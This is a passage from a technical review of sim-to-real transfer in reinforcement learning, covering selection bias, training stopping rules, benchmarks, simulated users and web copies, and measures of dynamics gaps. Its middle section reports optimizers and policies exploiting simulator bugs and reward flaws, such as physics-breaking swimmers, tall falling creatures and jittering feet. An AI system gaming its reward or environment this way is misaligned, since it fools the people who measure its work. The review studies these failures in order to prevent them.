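The bias cannot be negative. In each draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of θ*, the policy that is truly best. Because the errors are unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, the score of θ* averages out to its true value over many draws, so the highest score must average at least that much. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages. The bias is zero only if θ* has the highest score in practically every draw.

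In the ledge example the bias is 0.825 − 0.8 = 0.025, but the average shortfall when the winner is deployed is larger. Half the time the winner is the ledge, which is worth 0.75 rather than 0.8, so the winners' average true value is 0.775 and the shortfall is 0.825 − 0.775 = 0.05. The additional 0.025 is the average transfer loss.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. If ten policies are all worth exactly 0.5, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the ten will appear to score about 0.65 on average. With 100 policies the winner will appear to score about 0.75, and with 1,000 about 0.82. There is no transfer loss, since all the policies are equally good, but the forecast gets worse as the engineer tests more of them.

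These figures are only a rough guide to real training. Similar policies tend to share the same errors, so 1,000 slight variations on one gait amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent draws. On the other hand, a learning algorithm follows any change that raises the score rather than drawing policies at random, so it can move step by step into the region where the simulator's errors are most favourable.

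Averaging over more variants reduces the bias. If the errors in the example differ independently between variants, averaging over 100 variants cuts their standard deviation to 0.01, and the best of ten policies appears to score about 0.515. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in expectation, adding a variant never makes the bias worse. A policy's average score over n + 1 variants equals the mean of the n + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one variant at a time. The best single policy therefore cannot score higher than the average achieved by choosing the best policy separately for each of those smaller sets. But the bias can shrink slowly. In their toy problem, a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus sets the spring to fly as low as possible, and the bias is still about 0.9 metres after 30 sampled planets.

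### A stopping rule for training

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because it depends on the true best score. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how much a candidate policy loses on average against the best policy for the whole distribution of variants. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of variants and train a candidate policy on them.
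2. Draw several fresh sets of variants and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the variants that the reference trained on, with the same starting states and the same noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. From these differences, calculate an upper confidence limit on the candidate's average shortfall. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, increase the number of variants and train a new candidate.

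The reference policies have an advantage because they were trained on the variants used for the comparison. If training always found the best policy for its variants, this advantage would make the estimated gap larger than the true one on average, by exactly the simulation optimization bias, so a small estimate would be reassuring. In practice, the candidate sometimes beats a reference policy on the variants that the reference was trained on, which shows that training had not found the best policy. SPOTA then substitutes a better reference policy or counts the difference as zero. The confidence limit is therefore only approximate. SPOTA also needs a lot of computation, because each round trains several policies and keeps only one.

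Muratore and colleagues tested policies trained in simulation on two real machines. The ball balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They ran each policy 40 times on the ball balancer and 10 times on the cart-pole, without further training. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameters solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two runs on the ball balancer and in every run on the cart-pole. Policies trained with domain randomization, which uses many variants of the simulator, transferred in most cases.

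That comparison is good evidence against training on a single simulator but weaker evidence for the stopping rule. An existing method, EPOpt, also trained on many variants but had no such rule, and its policies transferred in most cases too.

The estimate also assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the training variants, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee for a real machine. All the policies lost more performance in the transfer on the cart-pole than on the ball balancer, and the researchers suspect effects missing from the model, such as wear on a plastic gear. If every variant leaves out the wear, drawing more variants won't reveal the problem. The candidate and reference policies all benefit from the same omission, so the estimated gap can be close to zero even when the candidate fails on the real machine.

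### Policies that depend on a simulator's flaws

Many policies that relied on such a shared flaw were easy to recognize afterwards because their behaviour was physically absurd. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which breed new candidates from the best-scoring ones. These algorithms aren't reinforcement learning, but they also select by score. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps. The method was accurate enough for normal movement, but its errors accumulated when creatures moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw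 them into the air.

A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground during a long step before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed them out again gave them free energy, which they used to vibrate across the floor.

Sims also had trouble with creatures that grew tall and fell over, because he rewarded speed over the ground. They exploited a flaw in the reward, not a dynamics gap, since tall things also fall over in the real world and the trick could work there. The twitching swimmers did exploit a dynamics gap, because their movements would not have propelled them through real water.

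In most of these cases, the researchers fixed the flaw and carried on, but fixing one flaw doesn't always prevent another exploit. When physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon, it placed all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, but the next result broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. The collection shows that such exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but not how often, because its stories were chosen for being surprising.

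In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot to match a popular simulated one. Their early policies jittered the feet, which moved the simulated robot forward but did nothing useful for the real one. To find the cause, they sent high-frequency motor commands to the simulated robot and checked whether it slid along the floor. They then adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until it stopped sliding. In other simulators, navigation agents have slid along walls that would have stopped a real robot.

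Fixing the contacts did not make the simulated ranking reliable. Lupu and colleagues then trained 2,304 policies and ran ten of them on the robot for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Ordinary errors of different sizes are enough to reorder policies with similar scores, even without an obvious exploit.

The jittering feet and twitching swimmers fit the pattern that Koos, Mouret and Doncieux proposed in 2010, in which the best simulated solutions rely on badly simulated effects. Engineers usually know roughly where their simulator is weak and avoid those areas, but an optimizer lacks this information. The complete maps of gaits that Mouret and colleagues made later also fit the pattern. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one apparently had only one, and one of the high-scoring regions in simulation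 did very badly on the robot. The pattern is only a tendency, however. The distances that the best simulated gaits covered on the robot had a standard deviation of 425 mm, slightly more than their average, so some of these gaits must have worked fairly well.

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, goes further, suggesting that a policy will exploit anything the simulator cannot penalize, such as by commanding a rapid oscillation that the motor cannot reproduce. The study restricts its policy to a few swimming parameters, so the simulated physics has to be right only for the motions those parameters can produce. As the paper acknowledges, it never tested an unrestricted policy on the fish, so its experiments do not prove the claim.

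A learned simulator can be wrong in a much larger range of situations. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt versions of a published neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained them on the 200 seconds of walking data that the network's developers had released. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes. In a conventional physics simulator, which stood in for the real robot, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Inside the networks, the policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' own policy. The recorded data contained no falls, and training led the policies to states and commands for which the networks wrongly predicted that the robot would stay upright.

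A common defence is to train several predictors and subtract a penalty from the reward where they disagree, since disagreement suggests unfamiliar territory. This did not solve the problem in Singh's tests. With the penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a simulator trained on 6 million transitions from the physics model, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step. (Singh attributes part of that failure to mistakes in scaling the data and to too little training.)

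Greater average accuracy did not help either. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' released network and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the physics model more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But in 13 of them, most of the trained policies failed to walk, while the original still produced policies that walked. The accuracy test used recordings of competent walking, whereas a policy in training visits many other states. The study covers one robot and one gait, with no hardware tests, but it gives good reason not to approve a simulator just because it predicts good behaviour well.

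### When learning continues in the target

An engineer can also let the policy keep learning after deployment to correct the source's errors, but the first updates can destroy what it learned in training. Yarden As, Dhruva Tirumala and colleagues study this failure, known as the "downward spiral", in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026).

This problem affects a common class of algorithms that train two neural networks together. The value network, or critic, estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Training shifts the policy network, or actor, towards the actions with the highest estimated returns. Both networks learn from a store of past transitions called a replay buffer.

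A critic trained in the source estimates the value of actions under the source's dynamics, so some of its estimates are too high in the target. The actor shifts towards the overrated actions, just as training in a simulator shifts towards overrated policies. These actions then take the robot into states that were rare in training, where the critic is even less accurate. Errors also spread between estimates, because the critic learns the value of each state partly from its own estimate for the next state.

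New data will lower an overestimate once the robot has tried the action, so the outcome depends on whether the critic improves before the actor acts on its mistakes. The analysis by As and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose each update of the critic multiplies its remaining error by at most q, which is less than 1, and the actor makes one update for every M updates of the critic. The distortion of the actor's update is then at most

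actor's learning rate × actor's sensitivity to the critic × q^M × critic's initial error

When q is 0.9, 90% of the critic's error remains if M is 1, but only 12% remains if M is 20. The analysis assumes the critic is already close to the right answer for its current data and improves steadily towards it. It explains why delay should help but does not guarantee stability for large networks.

They measured the spiral in a simulated race car whose dynamics changed slightly between the two stages of training. With the standard form of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, performance collapsed while the critic's estimates rose well above the returns the car actually earned. With an actor that learned more slowly and other precautions, most of the critic's errors stayed near zero and performance held up.

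Their main experiments consisted of more than 100 training runs on three real robots, with three random seeds per experiment. A Franka Emika Panda arm had to find and lift a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a given spot. The starting policies all solved their tasks in simulation but did worse on the real robots. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its goal. The Go1's drop was partly deliberate, because they trained it on a narrow range of speeds to leave room for improvement.

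| Change to the method | Result on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Update the actor after every critic update, with the same learning rate, instead of after every 20 with a lower one | Training became unstable and failed to improve performance on all three |
| Start learning at once, instead of first collecting 5 to 20 episodes with the policy frozen | Performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the car, but the arm learned successfully |
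| Reuse data from earlier real training runs | Learning was faster on all three |

Slowing the actor mattered most. The unstable runs in the first row also began with frozen episodes, so collecting data first was not enough to prevent the failure. But that comparison changed both the frequency and the size of the actor's updates, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Old simulator data also helped, even though it came from the wrong dynamics. As and colleagues started with equal shares of simulated and real transitions, then phased out the simulated ones over five episodes. This kept the critic's training data from changing abruptly and stabilized learning even without the frozen episodes. On the arm and the car, a larger initial share of real data made learning faster but less stable.

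With all these precautions in place, the arm achieved an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes of training on the real robot.

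## What happens to policies when the dynamics change: test results

The cleanest tests use a second simulator as the target environment, so the experimenter can change only the dynamics and train an expert policy in the target for comparison. Tests on real robots, real users and live websites are closer to what engineers care about, but something else usually changes along with the dynamics.

### The ODRL benchmark

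Researchers used to test their methods for off-dynamics reinforcement learning in environments they had built themselves, which made the results hard to compare. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared benchmark to solve this problem. The source environment is a standard one from the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the target environment is an altered copy.

| Task | What changes in the target | Number of targets |
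|---|---|---|
| Running with one of four robots | Friction or gravity is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the original | 32 |
| Running with one of four robots | Certain joints have a smaller range of movement | 24 |
| Running with one of four robots | Limbs or torso have a different size | 24 |
| Crossing a maze with a four-legged robot | The walls are in different places | 18 |
| Using a robotic hand, for example to open a door | Finger joints move less, or the fingers are shorter | 24 |

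The four running robots are the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper, and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Some of the changes are drastic. For example, in the hardest version of one Ant task, the ankles can turn through only 8 degrees instead of 40.

Only the dynamics differ between the source and the target. The states, actions, rewards and starting conditions stay the same. But some targets allow transitions that are impossible in the source. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, for example, includes an illustration of a target maze that lacks some of the source maze's walls. Eysenbach and colleagues' definition of the problem excludes such targets.

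In the main experiments, each method gets one million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Every policy has therefore practised in the target before its final test. This means that the benchmark measures how much performance is still missing after limited practice, which may be much less than the drop on first arrival. The score is

normalized score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

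with all three returns measured in the target. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, so the distance from 100 is a rough measure of the transfer loss.

Lyu and colleagues ran existing methods on a selection of these targets, and no method did best on all of them. PAR, which penalizes source data that looks unlike target data, had the best results on the running tasks but failed with the hand, where its value estimates were often far too high. This is the same kind of error that drives the downward spiral described in the previous section. Eysenbach and colleagues' method was one of only two that did fairly well with the hand. No method earned a meaningful return in the mazes.

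A standard algorithm often did well when it trained on source and target data together, as if both came from a single environment. Recordings of an expert in the source environment often led to worse scores in the target environment than recordings of a mediocre policy, possibly because the expert's recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour suited to the source.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that performance in the source does not reliably predict performance in the target. On one of the two tasks they examined, an Ant with half the usual friction, Xu, Bai and colleagues' value-guided filtering did well in the target but poorly in the source, while Eysenbach and colleagues' method did fairly well in the source and struggled in the target. Most of the other methods did well in both. This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because it covers only two tasks and compares learning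 methods designed to give up source reward for target reward. It does not test the case of an engineer choosing among policies that were all trained in the same way, purely to score well in the source.

### What newer methods score

The 2026 study of localized adaptation gives detailed scores for the benchmark's friction and gravity targets. Its setup is harder in one respect, because the learner gets only recordings, with one million transitions from the source and 5,000 from the target. Each cell below contains two scores. The first is for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm, on the pooled recordings. The second is for LoDADA, the study's method, which discards some of the source data that fits the target poorly.

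| Robot and altered quantity | × 0.1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 13 / 14 | 44 / 45 | 31 / 28 | 21 / 71 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 24 / 10 | 68 / 69 | 43 / 48 | 49 / 55 |
| Ant, gravity | 11 / 22 | 11 / 19 | 38 / 46 | 32 / 48 |
| Ant, friction | 55 / 54 | 59 / 56 | 18 / 62 | 8 / 29 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 20 / 71 | 30 / 45 | 32 / 40 | 5 / 9 |
| Walker2d, friction | 6 / 20 | 68 / 81 | 73 / 62 | 5 / 16 |
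| Hopper, gravity | 23 / 38 | 18 / 44 | 15 / 17 | 8 / 9 |
| Hopper, friction | 26 / 28 | 25 / 34 | 10 / 10 | 8 / 8 |

Pooling the data gives an average score of 28.0 across all 32 targets. Of three older specialized methods, two average less (27.7 and 25.8) and one slightly more (28.7), which agrees with the 2024 finding about pooled data. But three newer methods do better, averaging 31.5, 32.7 and, for LoDADA, 37.7. LoDADA's developers ran this comparison, so its lead might be smaller in an independent test.

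No method is best on every target. LoDADA has the best score on 18 of the 32 targets, and pooling beats LoDADA on five. BOSA has the lowest average score but comes first on three of the Ant targets.

The change in dynamics may account for only part of the 62 points between the average score of 37.7 and 100. The recordings came from policies of medium skill, which Lyu and colleagues describe as having a third to a half of an expert's performance. A learner trained only on those recordings might score well below 100 even if the source and target were identical.

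The table also supports the 2024 observation that a larger change is not always harder to adapt to. The direction of the change often matters more than its size. With pooled data, Ant scores 55 when friction falls to a tenth, but only 18 when it doubles. Hopper does worst when gravity or friction is strongest, and a tenfold reduction lowers its score less than a fivefold increase does. Walker2d's results with altered friction are closer to the expected pattern, since moderate changes lower its score much less than extreme ones.

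Such comparisons require caution because each target's scores are relative to its own expert. If fivefold gravity makes running hard even for the expert, a poor return can still produce a respectable score. The scores also come from only five seeds, so chance can affect them considerably. On HalfCheetah with fivefold gravity, the pooled-data score of 21 has a standard deviation of 21.

*DADIFF* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for the setup with live practice, again with one million source steps, 100,000 target steps and five seeds. The 16 targets have altered joints, limbs, friction or gravity, so here too only the dynamics change. One version of the method lowers the reward for source transitions that look unlikely in the target. It improves on comparable methods by 8.7% on average, and on most tasks it comes close to a policy trained for one million steps in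 the target itself, which leaves little transfer loss.

But the same version, which changes the reward of mismatched source data, fails badly on a HalfCheetah with "no thighs" and a Hopper with a "big head". A second version, which discards that data, does well on both. An engineer still has to test a method on the specific change in dynamics before choosing it.

Chen and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to the actions of a Walker2d with a damaged foot. PAR's average return was 2,943 without noise, then 2,374, 2,826 and 1,614 as the noise increased. The second noise level probably looks easier than the first only by chance, because the standard deviations across seeds range from about 470 to 1,070.

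### Drops on real robots

The benchmark changes one thing at a time in a simulator, but a real robot differs from its simulation in many small ways at once. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller for a Panda robot arm that pushes a cube to a chosen position and angle. The controller relies on the exact state of the simulation. The real robot doesn't have this information, so a second network estimates the cube's position and movement from three cameras and passes them to the controller.

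| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 99.2% of 1,000 | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Average steps in successful episodes | 26 | 78 |

A safety system stopped two real-world attempts, which the researchers restarted. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 70.4%. With only 25 episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the 76% success rate runs from about 57% to 89%, so the rate clearly dropped, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

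The success rate captures only part of the drop in performance. When a push went wrong, the policy usually recovered by touching the cube again or trying a slightly different movement, so it succeeded late instead of failing. If reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the return would fall by roughly half, while the success rate falls by less than a quarter. Comparisons of simulated and real success rates should therefore also include how long the successes took.

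Shcherba and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the dynamics. The real cube turned too far or not far enough in response to the same actions, especially when the arm tried to pivot it on a corner. Four of the six failed episodes ran out of time, and in the other two the arm pushed the cube out of the workspace.

The explanation is plausible, but the dynamics were not the only thing that changed. Real camera images replaced simulated ones, and the polystyrene cube became dented and rounded during the tests. The researchers had varied the lighting, backgrounds and colours in simulation to prepare the network for real images, but they did not vary the physics, which they left to future work. They used the tracking tags on the cube only to detect the end of an episode. Running the controller on the tracked positions would have removed most of the camera's influence and shown how much of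 the drop remained.

The performance drops on hardware in earlier sections are also hard to attribute. The race car in the study by As and colleagues overshot, which suggests wrong dynamics, but their robot arm relied on camera images, so its failed grasps could have come from either the dynamics or the images. Qian and colleagues' ultrasound policy collapsed because of a mismatch in the images, so its failure is not evidence about the robot's mechanics.

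These results show that a policy with a nearly perfect score in simulation can show anything from a moderate drop in performance to complete failure when the dynamics change. The tasks and mismatches differ too much to estimate a typical drop.

### When the environment is a person

When a language model talks with a user, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's message, and the transition is the user's reply. Developers often simulate the user with a second language model, since real people are slow and expensive.

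*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how replacing human users with language models changes an agent's test scores. The study used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customers and a program checks whether the company's database ends up correct. Only the user changed between tests. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when 451 human participants played the customers. It did better with most general-purpose language models in that role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

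The simulated customers were easier to serve than human ones. They gave more information at the start, were more polite and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of messages from people.

The 14-point gap is an extreme among 31 simulated users, and some came much closer. At matched levels of task difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. Four models built to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex role instructions. The human participants were also playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

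That study tested a finished agent, while *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when training depends on a simulated user. The researchers trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning, with the same reward and learning algorithm, and varied only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model, fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

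The researchers then tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. The same language-model judges scored every conversation, this time from 0 to 100.

| User in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

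The assistant trained with the role-playing user scores 88.5 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, a performance gap of 15.6 points. Before training, the assistant already scored 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned user, so about half of the gap would have appeared anyway. Another assistant scores 82.5 with the fine-tuned user, so the transfer loss is at least 9.6 points.

In the opposite direction, the assistant trained with the more demanding user shows no measurable loss when it works with the cooperative one. The invented driver who trained on ice, by contrast, drove too carefully on the dry track. Training in a harder source environment can therefore prepare a policy for an easier target, but it isn't guaranteed to.

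Changing the simulated user changes both the first message and the replies, and so both the starting state and the dynamics. A version of the role-playing user that began with a real person's first message and improvised the rest helps separate the two. It produced a better assistant than full role-play did, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user still beat that one 60% of the time on a benchmark based on real conversations. Most of this remaining difference presumably comes from the later replies. When both assistants talked to the fine-tuned user, the difference between them also grew over the conversation, as one would expect if errors compound.

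In their final test, Suh and colleagues had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so that training had no measurable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

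The reward also changed in this test, because human preferences replaced the judges' scores. But the two assistants' training differed only in the simulated user, which suggests that the simulated user caused the difference in their results. This is some of the clearest evidence that training against unrealistic responses can raise the simulated score by 20 points without helping real users.

Suh and colleagues replaced the model that role-played the user with newer and larger ones and found no significant improvement in the assistants, so fluent writing is apparently not what makes a simulated user realistic. Enlarging the fine-tuned user did help. On the benchmark of real conversations, the assistant trained with the smallest version beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time, and the one trained with the largest version did so 75.0% of the time.

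### When the environment is a website

Agents that operate websites have a similar problem. Live sites are awkward for training, so developers build copies. *Weblica* (2026) mentions that bot detection and timeouts, the latter a difference in dynamics, make results on live sites unstable. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent reconstructs sites from screenshots, though the researchers acknowledge that the copies are not exact.

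Agents can learn useful skills on copies of websites and transfer them to live websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) offers 153 rebuilt websites with 3,518 tasks, including some that require logging in or permanently change something on the site. A small agent trained there by reinforcement learning performed about as well on live websites as leading open-source agents. This result does not measure the performance gap, which would require scoring the same agent on the same tasks on both a copy and the original.

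The quality of the copies may also matter. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained on verified synthetic websites did better on three outside benchmarks than agents trained on unverified ones. They gained 6.2 percentage points on tasks compatible with WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, 14.2 on the simulated shop WebShop, and 16.5 on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. But the paper compares a complete training method with a simpler one, so the reward may have changed along with the websites. The gains were also largest on the two benchmarks that most resembled the training sites.

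A controlled test would keep the task fixed and change only the site. *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of the same websites and tasks, because live sites change too slowly and unpredictably for a systematic study. But a redesign usually changes what the agent sees as well as what its clicks do. Isolating the dynamics would require pages that look the same but respond differently.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that AI has advanced fastest where a training environment can reproduce the real task, as in mathematics and programming. He expects slower progress in professions that involve other people, who are almost impossible to simulate. He makes the same distinction in robotics between walking, where the floor does not react, and using a hammer, where small errors in the simulated grip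 can ruin the technique.

This argument rests on examples, and in most of them the dynamics are not the only difference. A proof checker gives mathematics an exact reward as well as an exact environment, so either could explain the speed of progress there. The floor is also not always easy to simulate, since Lupu and colleagues' early walking policies exploited errors in the simulated contact between foot and floor.

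Suh and colleagues' results offer some support for Lee's distinction. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the graders' criteria than the one trained with the role-playing user, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Both assistants were trained with the same reward, so the reward cannot explain this pattern. A realistic user seems to matter most when success depends on how the user responds.

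## Measuring the gap from recorded transitions

A drop in a policy's score does not show how much of the drop came from the dynamics, as the cube-pushing test in the last section illustrates. Engineers can also compare the dynamics directly. They record transitions in the target, put the source in the same states, apply the same actions and measure how far the results differ. This requires neither a reward function nor a finished policy. However, the same simulator can look excellent or useless depending on which data they collect, which states and actions they compare, which distance they use and how many steps they predict.

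### Collecting comparable data

The recording should contain the state and the action at every control step. *Physical AI* recommends keeping both the commanded action and the one the robot carried out, because success or failure alone does not show whether the problem is a dynamics gap or something else.

Timing errors are easy to mistake for a dynamics gap. In the audit of a learned simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D, Singh found that the released evaluation code fed the simulator every joint command one step late. This bug in the test raised the measured one-step error by 55%. At each reset, all twelve recorded commands were exactly zero. A policy network would practically never output that, so the zeros showed which command belonged to which state.

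The number of separate runs matters more than the number of transitions. Singh at first cut 3,200 overlapping trajectories from recordings that contained only four independent ones. The worst 5% of the 3,200 accounted for 93% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short stretches of data that the test had sampled repeatedly.

Engineers usually compare the two systems at recorded states and actions, because a simulator can start from almost any state but the real system cannot. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* that in a continuous state space, nobody can collect a batch of real outcomes for one exact state and action, so each recorded pair has only one next state. The simulator must also start from the full state, so if a recording omits an object's speed, the engineer has to guess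 it.

### One step, several steps and whole runs

The simplest measure is the one-step prediction error. The source starts from each recorded state s_t, takes the recorded action a_t and produces a predicted next state ŝ_{t+1}:

one-step error = average over t of distance( ŝ_{t+1}, s_{t+1} )

For a multi-step error, the source starts from s_t and takes the next h recorded actions, with each predicted state serving as the starting point for the next prediction. The engineer then compares the final prediction with s_{t+h}. Open-loop replay extends this to the whole run. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

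replay error = (1/T) × Σ ‖ s_t(source) − s_t(target) ‖²

where the sum covers the T steps of the run, and both environments receive the actions recorded in the target. "Open-loop" means that nothing adjusts the actions when the source drifts away from the recording.

Suppose drag slows a real cart by 0.1 m/s² and the simulator leaves it out. With 50 control steps per second, the position error after one step is 0.02 mm, so the simulator looks almost perfect. After t seconds of replay the error is ½ × 0.1 × t² metres, which is 5 cm after one second and 5 m after ten. The replay error averages the squares of these deviations, so here it grows with the fourth power of the run's length. Doubling the length multiplies the replay error by 16 in the same simulator, so replay errors from runs of different lengths are not comparable.

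A policy with feedback might correct almost all of this error. If it accelerates the cart by an extra 2 m/s² for every metre the cart lags behind schedule, and damps any oscillation, the cart settles 5 cm behind. The replay error correctly measures the drag's effect on a fixed list of commands, but it greatly overstates the effect on this policy.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound how fast errors can grow under a fixed list of actions. If every one-step error is at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most

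Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K is an upper limit on how much one step can magnify the distance between two states. The bound holds with either environment's K, so the smaller one applies. Distances grow here in the same way as the deviations in the section on predicted returns, except that K doesn't account for any corrections a policy might make.

One-step error is better for locating a fault, because every comparison starts from the true state and earlier errors cannot affect it. Longer horizons are better for finding small, steady errors like the missing drag. The summary figure must also capture the differences that matter. *Integration of the TIAGo Robot into Isaac Sim with Mecanum Drive Modeling* (2025) compares a mobile robot with its simulation by the total distance each travels under the same four-second commands, so a simulated robot that drove the right distance in the wrong direction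 would have an error of zero.

### Contact timing and starting pose

Replay is least reliable when objects are in contact. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) tested replay in the opposite direction, running 200 simulated cube-pushing runs on a real Franka arm. The arm's tip deviated from its simulated path by less than 1 cm on average, and deviated most while touching the cube. Part of the deviation arose because the real arm did not follow its commands exactly, and the test could not separate this tracking error from differences between simulated and real physics. According to the paper, open-loop replay is meaningful only for quasi-static tasks, which are slow enough that momentum matters little.

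A small error in an object's starting position can change when contact happens and everything that follows. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, replayed 3,525 recordings of a humanoid robot handling cups, balls and blocks. When a replay failed, their program shifted the object's starting pose slightly and tried again, up to a limit. With these retries, 98% of the recordings succeeded, from 93% for stacking blocks to 100% for putting a cup on a plate. Retrying is a sensible way to produce training data, which was their purpose, but it means the 98% doesn't measure the simulator's accuracy. To measure that, an engineer would report the share of plausible starting poses that reproduce the recorded outcome.

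*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reports a stricter comparison that started each replay from the matching object state. Replay reproduced the real success or failure in 79%, 87% and 91% of episodes on three tasks. On the task with 91% agreement, pushing a T-shaped block, 17 of the 80 pushes that succeeded on the robot failed in replay, while only one of the 112 that failed on the robot succeeded. The paper suggests slight mismatches in friction and starting state as the cause. This imbalance is to be expected even from a good simulator, because the recorded actions include corrections for what happened on the real table, which may be wrong for the simulated one.

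Aljalbout and colleagues call a high replay error a strong indicator of a large reality gap. Singh provides a counterexample. Singh built a physics model of the ANYmal by hand and used it to replay joint commands recorded in a learned simulator. After 100 steps, or two seconds, the replay was further from the recording than a forecast that the robot would stay still. Yet the policy released by the learned simulator's developers fell in only one of 80 episodes in Singh's model, because it received feedback on its leg positions and could adjust.

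### Distances between next-state distributions

When an environment is random, the engineer has to compare distributions of next states instead of single predictions. The usual choices are the total variation distance from earlier sections, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Wasserstein distance. KL divergence is an average log ratio:

KL(target ‖ source) = average over target outcomes of log( P_target(s'|s,a) / P_source(s'|s,a) )

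Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is why it is also called the earth mover's distance. Total variation doesn't account for how far the probability moves.

The choice of measure matters most when the distributions do not overlap, as when two deterministic simulators predict different outcomes. Asadi and colleagues show that KL divergence is then infinite and total variation is 1, however close the outcomes are, while Wasserstein distance equals the distance between them. The box from an earlier section stops at 20.0 cm in the source and 20.1 cm in the target. The table shows the effect of adding normally distributed noise of the same size to both outcomes.

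| Standard deviation of the noise | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Infinite | 1 mm |
| 0.1 mm | Almost 1 | 50 | 1 mm |
| 1 mm | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 mm |
| 10 mm | 0.04 | 0.005 | 1 mm |

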